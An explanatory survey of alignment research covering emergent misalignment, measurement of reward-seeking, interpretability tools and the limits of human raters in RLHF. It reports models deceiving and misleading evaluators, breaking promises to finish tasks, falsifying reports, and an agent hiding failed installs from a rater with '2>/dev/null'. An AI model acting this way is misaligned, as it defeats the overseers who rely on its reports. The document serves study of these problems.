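In this game, goal misgeneralisation became much rarer when 2 per cent of the training levels had a randomly placed coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could later find them anywhere. The designers still had to know which coincidence to break, and the amount of variation needed differed between games. In a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese near the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues' agent kept heading for the corner until they scattered the cheese over quite a large area. In another maze, they trained an agent to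 reach a yellow line, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. Nothing in its training had indicated whether colour or shape mattered, and it usually chose the gem.

A language model's training data contains far more coincidences than a video game does. If nearly all the business plans in the fine-tuning examples are sound, the rules "praise the plan" and "assess the plan" fit those examples about equally well. To separate the two, someone has to think to include well-presented plans that lose money on every sale.

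### Insecure code and bad advice

Betley and colleagues reported emergent misalignment in February 2025, after fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with insecure code. Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that models trained this way praise dictators and recommend crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers in 20 per cent of samples on eight questions that Betley's team had selected, and in 6 per cent on 48 questions the team had registered in advance. The lower figure is the safer guide to how widespread the behaviour was.

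As a control, Betley and colleagues kept the flawed code but reworded the requests to say the code was for a security course. Most of the broad misalignment disappeared. A reviewer could have found the security flaws in the original dataset, unlike the love of owls hidden in sequences of numbers. But she would probably have expected only a model that writes bad code. She couldn't have predicted the broad misalignment from the flaws alone, because the same flaws caused little of it when the requests were different.

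The effect isn't peculiar to code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, had GPT-4o write questions in eight other areas, including health, law and car maintenance, together with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. Fine-tuning on the wrong answers in any area made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, and fine-tuning on the correct ones did not. After training on bad advice about cars, one model answered a request for quick ways to make money with suggestions that included robbing a bank. Subtle errors, which a reviewer would find harder to catch, did slightly more damage than obvious ones. (That difference may come partly from the scoring, which set aside absurd answers as incoherent, and the obviously wrong data produced more of those.)

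Wang and colleagues also produced broad misalignment through reinforcement learning, by rewarding the reasoning model o3-mini for inaccurate answers. A reward is a single number and carries much less information than a written answer, so they infer that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents something like it. Some of their models did refer to a "bad boy" persona in their chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before answering. Realistic data caused broad misalignment less readily. Training a model on real coding tasks where it could cheat increased deception and sabotage of oversight but didn't cause broad misalignment. Data written by people caused it only when the model was already slightly misaligned or came out of training slightly incoherent.

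Nadaf looked for the effect in a single gradient step, using a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. For 75 groups of unrelated questions, he calculated how far the first step of fine-tuning would shift the model's preference from an aligned answer towards a misaligned one. Insecure code shifted it further than the same code with an educational framing in 69 per cent of the groups, but the difference was small. A first step on harmless chat shifted it further than either, so an engineer couldn't have used this measurement alone to tell a dangerous dataset from a safe one.

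After 375 steps, Nadaf's models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time, against 4.5 to 8.0 per cent for the educational versions. Betley and colleagues found the reverse with GPT-4o. Nadaf's rates are low and come from one researcher's work on one fairly small model, so they don't overturn the GPT-4o result, but they do suggest that a framing which makes data safe for one model may not make it safe for another.

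### Behaving well because a grader rewards it

In reinforcement learning, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that does what they want behaves exactly like a model that does whatever it expects the grader to reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call the second tendency reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a collaboration between OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research. They tell the two tendencies apart by changing what a model believes about the grader, much as Langosco and colleagues moved the coin.

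Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would be simpler, but a capable model may disbelieve it or recognise a test. In one transcript, the model reasoned that it should side with the users because that was what the graders would reward. So the researchers put the belief into the weights:

1. They chose a question of style with no right answer, such as whether to build a list in Python with a compact expression called a comprehension or with a for-loop.
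2. A language model wrote thousands of documents, including memos, news articles and textbooks, set in a world where the grader rewards comprehensions and users prefer loops.
3. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on these documents, and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. They gave both copies coding tasks and counted how often each used comprehensions.

The measure is the difference between the two rates:

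gap = rate(grader wants comprehensions, users want loops) − rate(grader wants loops, users want comprehensions)

A large positive gap means the model follows the grader. The documents have to present the grader's and users' preferences as conflicting, because a model that learns only what the grader prefers might assume that users prefer it too.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3. The run aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones, whether the other party was the users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents described a conflict between two of those other parties, so the later checkpoints hadn't simply become more responsive to everyone's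 preferences. The growth was clear on short Python problems but mixed on more realistic programming exercises.

A second experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, which it then needed to finish the job. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing by any means and leadership that demands honesty, and the other set reversed the roles. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke its promise.

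| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The 87 per cent is close to the late checkpoint's rate before it had learned from any of these documents, so learning that the grader rewards finishing changed little. Learning that the grader rewards honesty nearly stopped the lying, even though the same documents said OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished at all costs. The model became honest when it expected the grader to reward honesty, and it would have done well on an honesty test run while it held that belief. The same pattern appeared in a test where the model could falsify regulatory reports.

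There is reasonable evidence that the method measures what it should. When the researchers trained models to please the grader, the users or the leadership, the method mostly identified the right target, although the user-pleasing model still leaned towards the grader on three of four tests. Redwood Research, another safety organisation, supplied two models trained to cheat on coding tests. The gap for comprehensions was 86 percentage points in one, up from 33 in the original model, and 15 in the other, up from 2.

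However, the rise during training comes from one run of one model, mostly on short tasks. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents extensively before the method worked, so a small gap in a new model could mean either that the model isn't reward-seeking or that the documents didn't work. They also needed unreleased checkpoints, which an outsider would not have.

### Why a network is hard to follow

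In all these experiments, researchers infer what a model learned from how it behaves, because they can learn almost nothing from reading its weights. The philosopher Paul Humphreys called a process epistemically opaque when a scientist cannot know everything that bears on whether to trust its results. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, stresses that the person responsible can't survey the steps from input to output soon enough to use what she learns. To produce one token, a network with 100 billion weights performs roughly 200 billion multiplications and additions. A person following one per second without stopping would need more than 6,000 years.

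In *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, Søgaard (2024) calls a network inference-opaque if an expert can't tell by inspection why, in general, it gives a certain output for a certain input. He calls it training-opaque if the expert can't tell how its weights came from its training data.

Søgaard looks for the causes of opacity by taking simple models that people understand and adding one property at a time. A decision tree, which is a series of nested if-then questions, becomes impossible to follow when it has a million of them, though an expert can still trace each question back to counts in the data. Anyone can follow the calculations of a network with only two weights, but if it learned from small batches in a random order, each weight may depend on that order, and nobody can work backwards from the final values. Søgaard concludes that size is enough to cause inference-opacity and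 that training in order-sensitive steps is enough to cause training-opacity. He rejects some more popular explanations, such as the network's nonlinear functions, because small models with the same properties are easy to understand.

Inference-opacity comes from having too much to take in, so tools that summarise well could reduce it, though with some loss of accuracy. Søgaard compares this to summarising a novel, where a shorter summary leaves more out. Existing methods can remove 19 out of 20 weights from some networks with little loss of performance, but that still leaves 50,000 out of every million.

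He expects much less progress on training-opacity. Explaining how a network reached its final state would require its complete training history, and he compares the question to asking how someone became the person they are. Ai2's release of Olmo 3's data, code and intermediate checkpoints preserves a good part of such a history. But an engineer who replays it gets the same enormous number of adjustments, without an explanation of them.

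Inference-opacity is the more pressing problem when deciding whether to release a model. Someone who could read "go right" in the game agent's weights would know not to trust it, regardless of how it was trained. But to repair the agent, the developer has to know what in the training led to the rule. Schliesser worries about this kind of investigation, since he sees no equivalent for language models of the flight recorders that engineers use to reconstruct aircraft crashes.

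People are opaque too. Søgaard imagines a doctor whose sleep apnoea patients have all happened to have bushy eyebrows, and who now relies partly on eyebrows to diagnose the condition without realising it. Nobody can look inside her head to check, but anyone with access to a network's weights can inspect every intermediate calculation, and interpretability researchers try to make sense of those calculations.

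### Splitting activity into features

As a network processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers for each token, called activations. Individual numbers in the list rarely mean anything by themselves, because the network represents many more concepts than the list has entries and spreads each concept over many of them. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to untangle these concepts. In a common version, it works like this:

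1. Researchers run the language model on a large amount of text and record the activations, h, at one layer.
2. An encoder converts h into a much longer list, f = ReLU(W₁h + b₁). ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.
3. A decoder tries to rebuild the original activations from that list: ĥ = W₂f + b₂.
4. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖f‖₁. The first term penalises inaccurate rebuilding. The second penalises having many active entries, so that only a few are above zero for any one token.
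5. Researchers read the texts that activate an entry most strongly and give it a name.

Each entry is called a feature, or latent, and corresponds to a direction in the layer's activations. Gradient steps also set the weights of the encoder and decoder, so nobody chooses the features either. The autoencoder never rebuilds the activations exactly, and the part it misses has no names.

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to investigate emergent misalignment in GPT-4o. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same 44 questions and ranked the features by how much their average activation had risen. They then tested the top 1,000 by steering, or adding a feature's direction to the activations while the model writes, and identified the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. Adding one of these, which they named "toxic persona", made the original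 GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and subtracting it suppressed such answers in the fine-tuned models. It ranked only tenth by increase in activation, so the features that changed most were not the ones with the most effect.

This work is impressive because it finds a part of the network that controls a puzzling change in behaviour, but its coverage is limited. The researchers steered with about 0.05 per cent of the features, at one layer in the middle of the network, and they already knew which behaviour they wanted to explain.

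### Tracing a single answer

Circuit tracing, which Anthropic presented in two papers in March 2025, tries to show how a model's active features lead to its answer, which a list of those features doesn't show. It works on one prompt at a time. Researchers first train a replacement, built from sparse features, to imitate what parts of the model compute. They then run the prompt, record which features are active, and hold fixed the model's attention pattern, which determines how much each token draws on each earlier one. Fixing the pattern lets them calculate how much each feature contributed to later features and to the output. The result is an attribution graph, a diagram of features joined by arrows. The researchers prune the weak arrows, then suppress some of the features in the original model to see whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

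Willison (2025) highlights one of the method's findings, that Claude 3.5 Haiku used similar circuits to process the same prompt in three languages. But the method gave its developers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published came from that quarter.

To notice the loss in the houseplant case, the model has to connect a price on one page with a cost four pages later. An attribution graph could show what information passed between the two numbers. But because the graph fixes the attention pattern, it could not show why the model linked them or failed to, and the case may depend on that.

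### Words a model is ready to say

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which takes a cheaper approach. Their Jacobian lens translates activations into words that the model is disposed to say, either immediately or later. It starts from the Jacobian, a table of how much each number in the final layer would change if each number in an earlier layer changed slightly. Gurnee and colleagues average this over many positions in 1,000 prompts:

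J = average of ∂h(final layer, this or a later token) / ∂h(earlier layer, this token)

To read an activation h, researchers multiply it by J and then apply the model's own last step, which converts final activations into a score for every token. The highest-scoring tokens might be "orange", "lemon" and "fruit". Averaging captures what an activation tends to make the model say across sentences, rather than its effect in one particular sentence.

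The lens can reveal steps that the output doesn't contain. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting, the lens showed "nine" at some layers and "seven" at later ones. Swapping the directions for two words can also change an answer. After one such swap, a model that was about to name soccer as the sport it had thought of answered "rugby" instead.

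Gurnee and colleagues call the combinations of a few of these readable directions the J-space. It never explained more than 10 per cent of the variance in the activations at any layer, but it had a large effect on what the model reported. They split the representation of each concept into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it, then repeated the swaps with each part at equal strength. Swapping the inside part brought the new word into the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for the outside part, which held about 93 per cent of the variance.

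The other nine-tenths also does something important. In one test, the model had to continue a passage in which the next word had to be an adjective. It supplied one, but "adjective" never appeared in the lens. The word appeared only when the model had to name the part of speech, although the model had used that information both times.

Gurnee and colleagues report other gaps in the lens. Readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. Some readings from later layers make no sense either, and the researchers haven't measured how often that happens. The lens can only show concepts that fit in a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. They recommend the lens for flagging transcripts but are not comfortable claiming it is enough for monitoring, partly because a harmful behaviour might become so well practised that it bypasses the J-space.

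### Finding a cause without excluding others

Interpretability researchers get their best evidence by intervening in the network. Detecting a concept in the activations shows only that the information is there, and the network may not use it. If adding a feature produces a behaviour, then the feature can cause it, and if removing the feature stops the behaviour, then the behaviour depended on it, at least on the prompts tested. None of these results rules out other causes, which an overseer also needs to know about before approving the model.

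In their work on emergent misalignment, Wang and colleagues found ten features that could each push GPT-4o towards misalignment, so suppressing one wouldn't necessarily disable the rest. Their search started from features whose activation had risen, so it would have missed a feature that stayed equally active but came to affect the output differently. It would also have missed anything their autoencoder had failed to capture.

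Nadaf identified a small group of directions in the Qwen model and removed them from its activations throughout fine-tuning. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero, while removing random directions changed nothing. But removing the identified directions also prevented the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data, so they were not specific to broad misalignment. Three kinds of edit to the weights after training left the broad misalignment in place, and in one case most of the relevant activity returned in the directions that Nadaf had cleared.

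More training can suppress misalignment in tests without necessarily removing it. Wang and colleagues found that just 200 harmless examples completely suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code, as judged by the model's answers to a set of questions. Højmark and colleagues cite later work by Dubiński and others, which found that common fixes can hide emergent misalignment behind triggers in the context, where an ordinary set of questions may not detect it.

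Suppose researchers did find a flattery feature that was highly active while the model wrote its reply about the houseplant subscription. Turning the feature down might well make the reply blunter. But the model could criticise the logo, the name and the choice of plants and still not mention the £6, because it had never compared the two numbers.

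## What human raters see, judge and miss

A rater works from text on a screen. She can't see the model's activations or the data it learned from, and she usually knows little about the person who wrote the prompt. RLHF depends on raters making many thousands of decisions, most of them quickly.

### From prompt to label

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) report in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to help train InstructGPT, the family of models that preceded ChatGPT. It found them through Upwork, a freelancing website, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. OpenAI chose people who did well on a screening test, which scored them partly on how closely their rankings of answers matched the researchers' own.

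Customers wrote about 80 per cent of the 33,207 prompts behind the reward model's training data, using a test page on OpenAI's website. The contractors wrote the rest. Early users of the product therefore chose most of the topics, and the first people on its waiting list were OpenAI employees. OpenAI removed near-duplicates and personal details and took no more than 200 prompts from any one customer. Half of the prompts were no longer than 64 tokens, and the longest was 2,032, or about 1,500 words, so the houseplant plan, with its two figures four pages apart, would probably have been too long to include.

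For each prompt, a contractor saw between four and nine answers and did the following:

1. She worked out what the customer wanted. She could skip the prompt if it was too unclear or needed expertise she didn't have.
2. She scored each answer from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice.
3. She ranked the answers from best to worst. The interface encouraged ties between answers of similar quality.

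A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so each prompt produced between 6 and 36 pairs, and the contractors' rankings contained between about 200,000 and 1.2 million in total. Ranking saves a lot of labour, but it also multiplies mistakes. If only one of nine answers to the houseplant plan mentions the £6 loss, and the contractor ranks it last instead of first, she puts eight pairs the wrong way round.

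The guidelines called for helpful, truthful and harmless answers. Contractors put helpfulness first when labelling the training data, but in the final evaluations they put truthfulness and harmlessness first, which Ouyang and colleagues say they really cared about. The researchers deferred the harder question of when a model should refuse a user's request.

Guidelines for raters can also have unintended effects. When a user asked what would happen if a cannonball hit a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was "no way to accurately predict" the result. The researchers suspect that the model learned to hedge like this partly because they had told contractors to reward humility about what one knows, which led the contractors to reward hedging.

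The reward model learned only from which answer in each pair a contractor had ranked higher, so its training data left out most of her judgment. If she scored one answer 7, the data recorded the same preference whether she scored the other 6 or 1. It didn't include her reasons, or any doubt she had unless she declared a tie. Most comparisons had only one labeller because a second opinion cost money, so there was usually no record of whether someone else would have disagreed.

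### Raters today

OpenAI's labelling work has grown much larger since then. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), an article for the news site 404 Media, cites an internal document describing projects that can include more than 10,000 contractors. ChatGPT has more than 900 million users, or about 90,000 for each contractor.

An earlier article, Cox's *Inside 'Project Lily'* (2026), describes one of these projects, drawing on instruction guides, real prompts and an interview with someone who works on them. Hundreds of contractors read ChatGPT users' conversations, sometimes in full. For each task, they read the prompt, summarise what they think the user wants, then rate and critique several answers. The dashboard hides the username but sometimes includes a summary of the user's "memories", including details such as where the person lives and what they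 have used the chatbot for. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors had no such context. Cox also reports that Anthropic confirmed it uses human review to improve its models.

The written critique could supply much of what a ranking leaves out, if the training method uses the text. A contractor can write that an answer is pleasant but misses a £6 loss, and that she isn't sure about the tax advice. Under one guide, answers should be helpful, accurate and "appropriately warm". These criteria give her no reason to prefer the warm answer to the accurate one, but she still has to notice which one is accurate.

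### Disagreement between raters, and within one

The contractors in Ouyang and colleagues' study agreed with each other on 72.6 per cent of comparisons. Choosing at random between two answers, with no ties, would produce 50 per cent agreement. A second group, which hadn't taken the screening test and produced no training data, agreed slightly more often, at 77.3 per cent.

If every pair had a right answer and raters made independent mistakes, agreement of about 73 per cent would mean that each rater was right 84 per cent of the time (0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73) and wrong about one time in six. Random mistakes tend to cancel out over a large dataset. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI study, found that taking the most common label from three raters raised agreement with the researchers from 72 to 77 per cent, so at least some of the disagreement was random.

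InstructGPT is evidence that noisy labels can be good enough. Contractors preferred its largest version's answers to those of GPT-3, the model it was built from, 85 per cent of the time. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, the InstructGPT models made things up about half as often as GPT-3 did. Contractors who had not produced any of the training data liked the InstructGPT models about as much as contractors who had.

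However, agreement among raters is not evidence against mistakes that they all make. If no rater does the sums in the houseplant plan, they may all prefer the warm answer. Some disagreement also reflects real differences in taste or values, which shouldn't cancel out.

*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines whether raters agree with themselves. It uses two public datasets in which people gave scores out of 100. In PRISM they scored chatbots' answers, and in PluriHarms they scored how harmful a prompt was. A program found cases where the same person had scored two items with very similar meanings. The paper counts the two scores as inconsistent if they were at least 15 points apart.

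| Dataset | Similar pairs scored by the same person | Inconsistent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PRISM | 683 | 136 (19.9%) |
| PluriHarms | 673 | 240 (35.7%) |

Some of the PRISM pairs were exact repeats. One person scored the same exchange, in which the user wrote "Hello" and the chatbot offered to help, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which a person gave identical material very different scores. They attributed 25 to non-attitudes, a term from survey research for answers people give when they have no opinion to report, as when they must score a greeting. In another 14, the person seemed to have formed an opinion on the spot. One person gave 87, and later 54, to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it looked balanced the first time and evasive the second.

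The PluriHarms figure is harder to interpret. It comes from 100 people's scores on only seven pairs of prompts, and in four pairs one prompt was more harmful than the other, so a difference in scores was reasonable. In the other three, both prompts meant the same thing. A person's two scores for these pairs were within 15 points of each other in 71 per cent of cases and more than 30 points apart in 17 per cent. One person gave 100 to a request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version of it.

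These inconsistencies may bias the ratings. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13 points higher on average, and removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that unstable judgments tend to be more permissive. Part of this pattern may arise because someone who scores almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. It is also unknown whether a reward model trained without the inconsistent raters would be any better.

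Both datasets use scores rather than comparisons. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that choosing between a clearly better answer and a clearly worse one is easier, and that many such choices probably reflect stable preferences. Their evidence casts the most doubt on labels about harm, politics and tone.

They also describe how raters can interpret "helpful" differently, which consistency checks can't detect. One rater may take it to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. A rater who thinks feedback on a business plan should mainly be supportive will choose the warm answer every time, so repeating the question won't reveal that other raters use a different standard.

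### Raters who ask a chatbot

Some raters use AI to make the judgments they were hired to make themselves. Cox reports that contractors working on OpenAI's models have lost their jobs for this. He cites internal documents and three contractors, who spoke anonymously because they weren't allowed to talk to the press. Two of them said people had been fired or removed from projects for using AI. One admitted using it and shared what they presented as their termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work.

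It is hard to tell how common this is. One contractor said that employers had caught "tons" of people in a group of thousands, but that is an impression, and it leaves out people who weren't caught. Mercor, which employed two of the three contractors, told Cox that its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so.

Other contractors do much of the checking for AI use. They may not use AI-detection software, which their instructions describe as unreliable, or any other AI, including Grammarly. They look for repeated words, AI-style punctuation and suspiciously fast work. Most of these clues appear in written feedback. A contractor who only asks a chatbot which answer is better, waits a few minutes and selects that answer leaves almost nothing for a reviewer to find.

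A fourth contractor, who had worked on several companies' models, told Cox that they either chose at random or deliberately picked the worst answer. The contractor doubted that this made much difference with hundreds of other people rating, and was probably right. If each rater is normally correct 84 per cent of the time and 5 per cent of them start reversing their choices, the share of correct labels falls only to about 81 per cent. Raters who consult the same chatbot could do more damage, because they would all pick up its preferences and blind spots. Agreement between raters, the usual measure of quality, might even rise.

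### Work the rater cannot see

Even a careful and honest rater can judge only what she sees. When she rates a chatbot, she usually sees the whole answer, but when she rates an agent, a model that carries out tasks using tools, she may see only a small part of what happened.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) mathematically analyses partial observability, where raters see only part of what happens. In one example, an agent installs software and the rater judges it by a log. The agent can add `2>/dev/null` to a command to discard error messages. If the installation then fails, the log is blank at that point, and the rater can't tell whether an error occurred or the agent never tried.

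Some invented numbers show why this is a problem. Suppose a rater gives 5 points for a successful installation, −5 for a failed one and 0 if the agent didn't attempt it. When she sees a blank log, she thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that it hides a failure. Her expected score is then

0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × (−5) = −1

The agent loses 5 points for a visible error but only 1 for a hidden one. The instruction that hides errors still shows the message that appears when the installation works, so the agent loses nothing by using it every time. The software fails to install just as often as before, but training now favours the agent that conceals its failures. The advantage disappears only if the rater treats every blank log as a certain failure, which would unfairly penalise agents that had a good reason not to try.

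*When Your AIs Deceive You* assumes that the rater believes only in courses of events that could have produced the log she sees. Her uncertainty about what happened is reasonable, but the agent still benefits from it. The agent doesn't have to intend to deceive her, because training can select for behavior that exploits her uncertainty simply because it scores well.

This is a case of deceptive inflation, in which a policy makes its work look better than it is. The interview *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* (Filan, 2024) discusses both this and overjustification, in which the policy puts effort into making good work visible when it would have done better to continue the task. An agent that stops to write a long report after every small step might be an example. Rewarding agents for leaving a clearer record reduces deceptive inflation but can make overjustification worse.

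Showing the rater the commands as well as the log would solve the problem in the installation example, as long as she knows what 2>/dev/null does. But for a task that takes an agent several hours, she might have to read hundreds of pages. If a chatbot's answer about the houseplant plan includes a claim that it checked the figures, the rater also can't see whether it did, but she has the plan and can check them herself.

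### Wrong answers that persuade

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training makes a model's mistakes harder for people to spot. They used two kinds of task with known right answers and asked people to judge a model's output before and after RLHF:

- In QuALITY, a reading test, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five freelancers, all native English speakers, had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with the passage in front of them.
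- In APPS, a programming test, the model wrote a short program. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, and they could run it on tests of their own.

For the reading test, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model. They had noticed that people usually checked programs with two or three simple tests, so they imitated this by rewarding the language model for passing the two easiest.

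| Task and reward | Change in how often people approved the output | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | Wrong outputs approved after RLHF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' actual accuracy hardly improved. In the first reading experiment, people's judgments after RLHF were wrong 58.5 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance. The evaluators tried at least as hard as they had with the original model. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions and spent slightly longer on the RLHF-trained model's programs than on the original model's.

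Wen and colleagues also examined how RLHF changed the models' mistakes. The models often invented evidence both before and after training. Before training, this evidence was sometimes nonsense, and a model might start by defending one answer and end by defending the other. After training, the arguments were more consistent and the invented statistics more convincing. The programs became harder to read and avoided the errors that people usually look for first. They also passed the tests the students wrote, even though training had not used those tests.

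Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reviewed the study's code (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*) and found major bugs that made the training unrealistic and especially prone to reward hacking. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. The jump from 41 to 65 per cent is therefore not a reliable estimate of what ordinary RLHF does. Chandna and colleagues still consider it clearly true, in theory and in practice, that optimising for human approval gives a model an incentive to mislead people.

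This criticism applies less to the figures from before RLHF, when people already approved more than 40 per cent of the wrong answers on the reading task. The freelancers had three minutes, but the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute, so they must have relied heavily on the model's argument. Wen and colleagues chose the limit to match earlier studies, and they say visitors to public comparison sites may spend about a minute on each judgment.

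*Machine Bullshit* (2025) offers some indirect support for the general worry. After RLHF, more than 80 per cent of a model's responses received an evaluator's top rating, a rise of 48 per cent. In a test based on an online marketplace, the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. The test measured the model's language rather than whether anyone believed it, so it doesn't replace Wen and colleagues' experiment.

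### Better raters and better instructions

Developers have responded partly by hiring people who know more. Scale AI began with large numbers of workers labelling text and images, and has gradually recruited better-paid contractors with doctorates, nursing qualifications and other advanced degrees, according to Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal* (2025). OpenAI increasingly uses newer suppliers such as Mercor, which specialises in finding experts. Some assignments pay more than $50 an hour, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*.

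An accountant would be much more likely than a random contractor to compare the price of a houseplant box with its cost, but she needs enough time to do so. bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes a communications expert, under the name Victoria, who rated outputs for a leading AI lab through one of these suppliers. She says that soon after she started, the client sharply cut the time for each task, withheld pay for work that ran over and tripled the number of workers. This is one person's experience on one project, but if it is at all typical, some developers are paying for expertise under conditions that make it hard to use.

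Expertise doesn't remove disagreement. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, OpenAI's researchers agreed on only about 65 per cent of the hardest comparisons. When they discussed the comparisons, agreement rose to about 95 per cent. Discussion probably corrected some oversights, but people can also talk each other into the same mistake. Discussing hundreds of thousands of pairs would also be slow and expensive.

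A cheaper option is a written rubric, which replaces the general question of which answer is better with specific ones, such as "Does the answer compare the plan's prices with its costs?" A rater asked that question will probably find the £6 loss, and two raters are more likely to agree on what the question means than on what "helpful" means. But someone has to think of the question first. Ouyang and colleagues used a simple rubric of yes-or-no questions, but dropped one about whether an answer was potentially harmful because it required too much speculation about how people would use the answer.

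Rubrics work best where a developer can say in advance what a good answer contains, so they are more useful for accounting, medicine and code than for a letter of condolence. A detailed rubric also makes it easier to have another model do the rating.

### Using models to help people judge

Scalable oversight refers to methods that try to keep human judgment reliable on tasks that people can't easily check alone. Most give the rater help from a language model. This is consistent with the ban on contractors using AI on their own, because a developer can choose and test the assistant it provides but doesn't know which chatbot a contractor has secretly consulted or what she asked.

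In one method, model-written critique, a second model lists possible faults in the answer and the rater decides which are real. If the critic points to the £20 on one page and the £26 on another, the rater can confirm the loss in seconds. This uses the rater's time well because checking a specific complaint is usually easier than searching for a fault.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a language model to critique code. On naturally occurring errors, people preferred its critiques to those of human contractors in 63 per cent of cases, and it caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code. But it also reported bugs that didn't exist, which could lead reviewers into mistakes they wouldn't have made alone. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer false ones, so their contribution was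 mainly to filter out false alarms.

In debate, two models argue for different answers and try to expose each other's errors, and the rater picks a winner. Researchers hope that the truth is easier to defend than a lie when a capable opponent is looking for weaknesses. They often test debate on QuALITY passages that the debaters can read but the judge can't, which imitates a situation where the models know more than the person.

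Khan and colleagues reported in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) that human judges reached 88 per cent accuracy after a debate, compared with 60 per cent when they had neither the debate nor the passage. However, any information about the passage would help a judge who hasn't read it. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), by Michael and colleagues, makes a more demanding comparison, between debate and a single adviser assigned to argue for the wrong answer half the time. The debaters were mostly human. Judges were right 84 per cent of the time after a debate and 74 per cent of the time with the single adviser. More skilled debaters raised judges' accuracy in debates but lowered it when they acted as the single adviser. A more persuasive assistant can therefore make a rater less accurate if nobody contradicts it.

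These results are promising, but the models are several generations old and the tasks have clear right answers. Wen and colleagues also note that most work on assisting raters hasn't measured whether the help works on subtle, misleading errors. An assistant that finds ordinary bugs might miss the ones that remain after a model has trained against human checking. They tried one automatic aid, a probe that looks for signs of bad behaviour in a model's activations. It had detected almost all the flawed code from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write it, but it did little better than guessing on Wen and colleagues' own model. That model came from the training set-up that Chandna and colleagues criticise, so the result needs repeating with a sounder set-up.

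Another approach is to work with poor labels. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues at OpenAI used a small model to stand in for a human supervisor and a large one for a future system with more knowledge than its supervisor. They trained GPT-4 on labels, mistakes included, from a model of about GPT-2's ability. GPT-4 outperformed the smaller model. With an extra training term that reinforced its own confident answers, it came close to GPT-3.5's level on language tasks. It gained much less at predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the task closest to RLHF.

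The method works when the student model is already better than the teacher at identifying the right answer and the teacher's mistakes are too irregular for the student to learn easily. Human mistakes may be more regular. If raters nearly always prefer a warm answer to one that works through the calculation, a capable student can learn to predict their preferences very accurately, including the mistaken ones.

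## The reward model that stands in for the raters

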